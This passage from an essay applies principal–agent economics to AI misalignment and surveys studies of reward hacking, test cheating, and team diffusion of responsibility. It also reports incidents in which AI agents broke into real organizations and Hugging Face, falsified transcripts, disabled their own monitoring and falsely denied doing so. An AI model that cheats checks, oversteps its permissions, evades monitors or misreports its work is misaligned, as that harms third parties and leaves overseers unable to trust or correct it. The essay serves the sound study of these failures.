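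The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards. In each of 80 rounds, it picks a set, the solver trains for 75 steps, and then the auditor trains for 75. The controller measures the result on problems held out from training and updates its estimate of that set's value. It chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random score for each set around its estimated value and picks the set with the highest score. The scores vary more for sets with little recent evidence, so the controller keeps exploring them.

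Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with three others that used the same number of training steps. They define a hallucination as an incorrect solution that the solver submits instead of declining.

| Training method | Solver's reward for a wrong answer | Solver's reward for declining | Hallucinations, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | 62.2% |
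| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | −1 if caught, 0.1 if not | 0.1 | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | Varies | Varies | 28.6% |

The fall from 59.8% to 28.6% is the 52% reduction that Agarwal and colleagues report.

Most of the drop in failures seems to come from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed 58% of the time, not much less than before training. But it chose well which problems to decline, since it failed on 86% of those when forced to answer. A solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining didn't learn to choose well. It declined 97.5% of the time and solved almost nothing.

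It is less clear from the experiment whether the rewards had to adapt. The controller used each of the eight sets 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates for them were nearly equal, so it hardly favored any of them. Averaged over the run, declining earned the solver about 0.17 and an uncaught wrong answer about 0.02. In all three comparison methods, the two earned the same. The solver may therefore have learned to decline because declining earned more on average, whether or not the controller chose well. A comparison with random switching among the eight sets, or with rewards fixed at their average, would have been more informative.

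Oversight collapsed in the run with fixed default rewards, where the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain that it had too little incentive to keep checking once correct answers became common. But the solver was still wrong on about 60% of held-out problems at the end, so a shortage of errors can't be the whole explanation. Silence was also the safe choice under the default rewards, which deducted 2 from the auditor's reward for an invalid test but nothing for staying silent about a wrong answer.

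On 400 newer programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the adaptive method's hallucination rate was 57%, compared with 84% for the method with rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems, and it declined so often that its overall value to the principal was lower than the untrained model's. Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

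The controller relied on correct tests to measure its progress, but an auditor is most useful where no such tests exist. For those cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, so the auditor can't reliably hide errors by not flagging them. If the judge sees 5% of the unflagged answers, each sampled answer has to count 20 times in estimates of overall quality, which makes the estimates noisy.

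### Contracts for AI agents at work

Rauba and colleagues apply the principal–agent model to systems in which one AI model delegates tasks to others. The supervising model can't take in everything its subordinates read or interpret their internal calculations, and checking every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Rauba and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a contract would be here, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of signing. They defend the assumption that the agents are rational by pointing out that training optimizes an objective. This argument is weak, because a model trained to optimize an objective need not pursue that objective itself.

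Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes something closer to an employment contract for personal assistants that keep the same memory and accounts for months. An assistant would earn computing time or wider permissions for verified good work and lose them for bad work. In Su's model, this requires the assistant's identity to persist. An assistant that starts fresh with each task resembles a completely impatient agent in Radner's model, because future rewards can't influence it.

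Su also ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success. Giving the models more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that cost, the extra resources produce more successes for the money only if the success rate would otherwise be below 1/4.8, or 21%. But a model with more resources may do better even without a reason to try harder. To test incentives, an experimenter would have to promise the resources for later tasks and measure performance on the current one.

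## Whether AI misalignment is a hidden action or a hidden type

Suppose a coding assistant can't get its program to pass a test, so it writes code that recognizes the test's input and returns the expected answer. The company using the assistant could check its code more carefully, or replace or retrain the assistant. Which remedy works depends on why the assistant cheated.

If the cause is a *hidden action*, the assistant cheated because its situation rewarded cheating and the checks were weak. Other capable systems would probably do the same in its place, and it would behave well if cheating were no longer rewarded. The remedies are better incentives and oversight. If the cause is a *hidden type*, training gave the assistant a lasting unwanted goal, which it had before the task and will bring to the next one. The remedies are selection, screening and retraining.

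Rauba and colleagues match problems to remedies in this way, and want screening tests that can tell superficial alignment from robust alignment. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the same matching to companies that adopt language models. It classifies running a benchmark before choosing a model as screening, and checking the model's answers afterward as monitoring.

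### The case for each view

The hidden-action view easily explains why one system can behave well on one job and badly on another. Its remedies also don't require understanding how the system works internally, so a company can apply them to a model it didn't build and can't retrain.

The best argument for the hidden-type view is that developers usually fix a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, before it starts work. After that, an incentive can affect the model only through the goals it learned in training. If one of those goals is unwanted, better checks may only delay the misbehavior until the model reaches a situation without them.

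The two views overlap because a tendency to cheat whenever the checks are weak is itself a lasting trait, like Ben's tendency to use more medical care when he is insured.

A mixed view is that training turns rewarded actions into lasting dispositions. Weak tests during training create a hidden-action problem, which can result in a finished model that cheats even where it gains nothing. Better tests would have prevented this during training but can only contain it afterward.

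### What each view predicts

Suppose a system cheats when

b + t > pL

where b is its gain from cheating in this setting, p is the chance of getting caught, L is what it loses if caught, and t is its own inclination to cheat, in the same units. In the purest hidden-action view, t is zero for every system. In the purest hidden-type view, differences in t are so large that b, p and L hardly matter.

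Let b be 10 and L be 100, and compare system A, whose t is 0, with system B, whose t is 15.

| Chance of getting caught | System A | System B | Effect of replacing B with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Cheats | Cheats | None |
| 20% | Complies | Cheats | Stops the cheating |
| 30% | Complies | Complies | None |

A researcher who compared the systems only at 5% would blame the setting, and one who compared them only at 20% would blame system B.

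If the stakes double, so that b is 20 and L is 200, A still complies once the chance of getting caught reaches 10%. B now complies at 17.5% instead of 25%, because its fixed inclination matters less when more is at stake. In a new setting where cheating gains nothing, A never cheats, while B cheats whenever the chance of getting caught is below 15%, so cheating for no gain is the clearest sign of a lasting inclination.

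A system with a long-term hidden goal could break this pattern. Its t might be zero on ordinary tasks and very large on the rare occasion that served its goal, like that of the bookkeeper who would steal nothing less than a million. It would also behave better under closer oversight, so an improvement after tighter checks doesn't rule out a hidden type.

A clean experiment would vary the model and the setting independently, as the South African lender separately varied who borrowed and what they owed. Researchers would train many copies of one model, half in an environment where cheating earned rewards and half in the same environment with the loopholes closed. They would then test every copy under each combination of high and low stakes, strong and weak checks, and familiar and unfamiliar tasks, including some tasks where cheating gained nothing. The tests should not be recognizable as tests.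 Every copy would also need to be capable of cheating, because otherwise a low rate of cheating might only reflect a lack of skill.

### The same model in a different setting

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, kept the model fixed and changed its input. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code tailored to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

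When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents had the same weights, so the setting can greatly change how often the same model cheats.

It is less clear that the agents were responding to *incentives*. An accepted cheat also showed them a method that worked and suggested that cheating was allowed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Agents that mainly feared getting caught would probably have reacted more strongly, although the note included no warning that their own work would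 be audited.

The cheating could also be mistaken for a lasting trait. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat then received a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not carry over to a new conversation.

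Vaid also compared models:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Both the model and the setting matter here. Models also differ in how sensitive they are to a teammate's example, so a single number like t can't fully describe them.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, so it had evidently noticed the problem. This is good evidence for a difference between models, though a model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of not cheating in 84 cases. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Commercial models also differ in so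 many ways that we can't tell from these comparisons which part of their training is responsible.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

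The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, their detection rate was 59 percentage points lower, so they missed about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents' 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for these three behaviors. This calculation could mislead, because the teams that tested their programs may have differed from the others in other ways.

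Stronger evidence comes from changing who was responsible. When the manager wrote a safety specification and gave one programmer authority over the whole system's safety, the teams did about as well as single agents. Reorganizing the teams therefore solved the problem without retraining, as the hidden-action view predicts. Having agents review each other's code didn't reliably help.

But these agents had no obvious reason to shirk. They shared the same goals, and each mostly kept to its own assignment, which is often what a manager wants. LaCroix notes that missing information can cause a principal–agent problem even when both sides want the same thing. Rewarding such agents more for safety might improve safety less than telling one of them that it is responsible for it.

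The second task was to build a news recommender that balanced readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The three behaviors consistently helped explain the gap only for Opus 4.7. A model that does badly in a team on one task may therefore do well on another. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

### The same setting with a different model

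*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) kept the tests fixed and retrained the model. The tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better explanations of the reasons | 3% |
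| A larger set of those examples | 1% |
| Examples of advising *users* about ethical dilemmas | 1% |

The setting was the same each time, so the differences must come from the model. This supports the hidden-type view and its remedy. The advice examples are particularly encouraging because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. These examples also led to better results in a broader automated audit.

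Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered the test scores but didn't reduce misbehavior in the broader audit. A developer who screened the model with those tests alone would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude resorted to blackmail because its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They don't think training had rewarded blackmail. A bad disposition can therefore come from a gap in training as well as from a bad reward. The setting also mattered, since Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The tests were fictional, and the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards it.

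Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment in a statement of research priorities, so it is harder to weigh than an experiment. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious method also failed to generalize. If dispositions are often this narrow, retraining may fix a model's behavior in one setting and leave it unchanged in others, and saying that a model has a single type may be misleading.

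In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But benchmarks could already measure these problems, which may make them easier to fix than a goal nobody has noticed.

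The most direct test of the mixed view is Jose and Stastny's experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). They trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Some copies could earn rewards by cheating, while others trained in a version with the loopholes closed. They then tested the copies in unrelated situations, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed.

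Copies that had learned to cheat misbehaved more in these situations, but copies from the version without loopholes didn't. Rewarding one kind of cheating had produced a broader disposition to misbehave, as the mixed view predicts.

The reward didn't determine the result by itself, however. Other copies earned the same rewards for cheating, but their instructions during training described it as acceptable. They also learned to cheat, yet misbehaved about as little elsewhere as copies that had never learned to. The model may have learned something different from cheating when it had permission. (Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no benefit from such instructions.)

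They also tried to change the model's attitude in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Asking a model about its beliefs can therefore be a poor way to screen it.

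It is also uncertain how long the effects of retraining last. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study in which the effects of similar early training often disappeared during later training, so a disposition that seems lasting may persist only until the next round of training.

None of these experiments systematically varied the stakes, and a system that misbehaved only on rare, important occasions could have passed all of them. They also covered only a few models in a few artificial settings, and some rankings of the models reversed when the task changed. A developer therefore can't assume that two systems misbehave for the same reason.

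Both the model and the setting may need to change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents to weak operational security as well as to the models' tendencies. In the earlier example, retraining system B until it behaved like system A would still leave it cheating whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10%. Raising that chance above 25% would stop both systems, but only if neither could tell when nobody was checking.

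## Inferring an AI system's goals from its record

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backup of a customer's data. At least four explanations would fit:

- **Inability.** The agent couldn't tell that the files were a backup.
- **Misread instructions.** It recognized the backup but thought it had permission to delete it.
- **Recklessness.** It knew the deletion might do harm and went ahead because that was the quickest way to finish the task.
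- **Contrary goal.** It wanted the data gone, and the task gave it an opportunity.

All four explanations predict the deletion, so the deletion alone does little to distinguish between them. The developer can learn more by questioning the agent and running it again with one thing changed.

| Explanation | Recognizes a backup when asked separately | Stops if the instructions forbid deleting backups | Stops if a harmless method is just as easy |
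|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | No | No | Sometimes, by chance |
| Misread instructions | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, by chance |
| Recklessness | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Contrary goal | Yes | Only if it fears getting caught | Only if it fears getting caught |

Real cases are harder to classify. An agent that never checks what it is deleting is partly unable and partly reckless. An agent with a contrary goal could also pass every test in the table if it recognized them as tests, much as a strategic firm can imitate a committed one.

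### One behavior, many goals

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by its goals and its *planner*, the process that turns those goals into actions. An observer sees only the actions, which may come from a perfect planner that always picks the best action for the agent's goals or from a faulty one that makes mistakes.

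Suppose the server agent does what its users want on 99 kinds of job and deletes the backup on the hundredth. Each of these descriptions fits:

1. It wants what its users want, and makes a mistake on the hundredth job.
2. It wants to do exactly what it did on all hundred jobs, and makes no mistakes.
3. It wants nothing, and follows a fixed set of habits.
4. It wants the opposite of what it did, and always picks the worst action for its goal.

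The four descriptions agree about every action in every situation, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1 however long the record gets. Armstrong and Mindermann show that breaking the tie by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help. The last three are hardly more complicated than a list of the agent's behavior. The first has to specify both what users want and when the agent goes wrong, so it is probably no simpler than the others and may well be more complicated.

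To infer an agent's goals from its record, an observer has to assume something about the agent's mistakes. Economists' models assume that the agent makes none and that the principal already knows the agent's tastes. In everyday life, if someone breaks a vase and hides the pieces, we assume he hid them on purpose.

The theorem matters more to a developer who is improving the agent than to one who only wants to predict its current behavior, since all four descriptions give the same predictions. If the first description is right, the agent should stop deleting backups once it plans better. If the second is right, the agent had no mistakes to correct, and more ability will only help it achieve the goal it already had.

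### Systematic and random errors

One way to learn about mistakes is to give a model the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the correct result. *Variance* measures how widely the model's results scatter around that average.

| What the agent spends | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
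|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 or 110, equally often | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses *error-incoherence* to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. If a system consistently pursued the wrong objective, its error would be mostly bias, while failures that are mostly variance would resemble industrial accidents. The paper found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error came from variance. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, though larger models were more incoherent in several settings. In an artificial task, variance increasingly dominated the error as models grew.

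This is some evidence against the idea that capable models mostly fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. But bias doesn't establish a contrary goal, since an agent with an out-of-date price list might also overspend by 10 every time. Variance doesn't rule one out either, because a violator in the inspection game does best by being unpredictable. A model whose errors are mostly random on average could still fail systematically on one rare kind of task.

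### What a clean record rules out

An agent that fails each test independently with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests in a row. For 1,000 tests, that chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A clean record of 1,000 tests therefore puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, and an agent at that bound would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
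|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent worse than the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. The probability that this agent is worse than the bound also depends on the prior.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests are ten scenarios run 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same scenario. The developer then has only ten observations, and the agent could fail in up to 26% of scenarios.

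Most importantly, the tests have to resemble actual use. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

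Anthropic later built a simulation of the circumstances behind these incidents, in which the only solution to an exercise lay outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the worst incident, did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The simulation is designed to draw out bad behavior, so this rate doesn't predict how the model will behave in ordinary use. But a model can evidently have a tiny average failure rate and still fail very often in particular circumstances. Anthropic's tests before release had never combined the circumstances behind these incidents.

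### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization, tests AI models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

At that rate, 1,000 clean tests would include only 40 in which the model voiced no suspicion. A developer who trusted only those 40 could rule out failure rates above about 7%, or some 72,000 failures in a million uses. Her estimate would be too cautious if suspicion didn't affect the model's behavior, but it might not be cautious enough, because the model could have had unstated suspicions in those 40 tests.

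In Anthropic's simulation, models seem to have behaved worse when they suspected they were being tested, the opposite of what we might expect from a factory owner who knows when the inspector is coming. Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they regarded the situation as fake in some way. They were right, so the test may overstate the harm they would do if they were sure that real people could get hurt. The danger is that a model may also mistake the real world for a test, as seems to have happened in the original incidents.

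### Exercises that reached real companies

The incidents all happened during security exercises in which a model had to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it withdrew this explanation, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

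Anthropic tested the July explanation on Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions. So the model could recognize most of the evidence, which counts against inability as the explanation.

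The investigators also replayed parts of the incidents with edited evidence to see what the models would do.

| Model | Change in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Said they might be real far more often, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the systems were real | Always abandoned its original route |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up without penalty | Always gave up soon after losing its target |
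| Opus 4.7 | Further evidence that the company was real | Acted about as often |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | Acted against the company in 23% of replays instead of 69% |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to having misread its instructions. It usually said that the company was real and that it had permission to attack, and it mostly held back when it saw that it had none. But it had hardly considered permission, and when the investigators asked who had authorized the attack, it always admitted that nobody had.

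Recklessness better describes Mythos 5's behavior, because the model carried on when it thought the systems might be real. It may have done so partly because it tended to continue what it had already started. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The evidence against a contrary goal is fairly good. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6, which caused the fourth incident, tried to abandon its task eight times, but another configuration error stopped it. A model pursuing access for its own sake would have had little reason to quit. Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and traced part of the problem to training. On a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while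 a version with more training in appropriate boundaries averaged 2.8.

This is a company's assessment of its own products, and the replays began from transcripts in which the models were already well into a wrong course of action. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six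 days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

Inability and misread instructions explain little of the agents' behavior. The instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they didn't need to steal them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

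Recklessness in pursuing the task explains most of this, but some agents ran experiments that might help the others even though doing so ruined their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. That inclination may have come from training, which an OpenAI researcher told them had sometimes taught agents to collaborate. If Wijk and colleagues are right, these agents were pursuing something beyond their own assignments, though nothing in the investigation suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

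At least 20% of the agents also showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to deceive the scorer, and none mentioned deceiving people. The falsified entries the researchers found were small tests, but the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

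The investigators couldn't run the main model again, so they had no equivalent of Anthropic's edited replays, and their verdict on motive relies heavily on what the agents wrote. They also needed AI help to read so many transcripts, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

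### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

OpenAI disclosed two smaller cases in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In one, an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new version removed its monitoring to match a reference copy, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents.

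OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents trying too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Over-persistence is a plausible explanation for the removal of the monitoring, since matching the reference copy was part of the job, and a misread instruction is a plausible one for the alerts.

The false denial is harder to explain, because the monitoring was already gone by then. The agent may have wanted to report a clean success or avoid oversight, or it may have summarized its work badly. A useful experiment would give many agents the same job with different reference copies, some without monitoring and others without a harmless feature such as a color theme. If agents removed both equally often and falsely denied it equally often, sloppy work would be the better explanation. If they lied mainly about the monitoring, evasion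 would become more likely, though they might also lie because they expected more blame for removing it. OpenAI says it is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring.

### Reasoning and internal measurements as evidence

All three investigations used the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. By the informativeness principle, this reasoning is useful if it changes the odds between explanations once the actions are known.

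Confessions usually change the odds more than excuses do. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about cheating, which an agent trying to look innocent would be unlikely to do. Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which could be a sincere mistake or an excuse. If a sincerely mistaken model would write this 90% of the time and a model looking for an excuse would write it 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the statement barely changes the odds.

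Excuses can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's AI monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions. The reverse happened with the internal research model, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. The monitor did worse with the reasoning in the Mythos 5 case because it took the model's explanations at face value, whereas a perfect judge could never do worse with more information.

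Written reasoning may also become less useful. UK AISI finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a substantial decrease in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in their technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

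Measurements of a model's internal activity don't depend on its honesty. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into text. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. To turn that figure into a likelihood ratio, we would need to know how often the tool gives the same reading when a model sincerely believes it is in a simulation.

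The tool's output is also sometimes made up, and it can be ambiguous. For 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the output consistently described the model as rationalizing, for example by "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the output may have been a description of the text. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behavior alone, so these results can go beyond its limits, but someone still has to decide which internal patterns count as a goal and which as a mistake.

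### Copies of one model

In one of the incidents, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 all mistook the same real company for the fictional target. If four independent contractors each had a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, all four would make it one time in 10,000, whereas four copies of a model that share the same misconception would all make it one time in ten.

The agreement between the runs is therefore good evidence that the mistake was systematic, but little evidence of whether the exercise or the model caused it. A developer who compared one run with the other three would find nothing unusual, just as comparing agents with each other reveals nothing unusual when they all shirk together. The same problem affects large groups. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack quickly joined in, but nearly all were copies of one model. They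 were also reading each other's messages, and cheating can spread between agents, so the group provides far fewer than 533 independent observations.

Different models are better peers for comparison. Anthropic placed nine of its models at the moments just before the harmful actions in three of the incidents and let each continue for one turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Every other model held back more than half the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did, so the situation alone doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did. But Opus 5 almost never held back on the internal research model's transcript, so a model that looks careful in one situation may be careless in another. All nine models also came from the same company and probably share some weaknesses, so comparing them with other companies' models would be more informative.

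### A low estimate that depends on capability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

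METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

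The reason for a low estimate of catastrophe risk matters as much as the number. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and a 1% chance that a model with such a goal would cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.2%, and it would be the same if the two chances were swapped. But if a more capable successor raised the second chance to 50%, the risk would be 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second. The developer can't tell which case she is in from the current model's record if it contains no catastrophes, because the chance of such a record is 99.8% in both cases.
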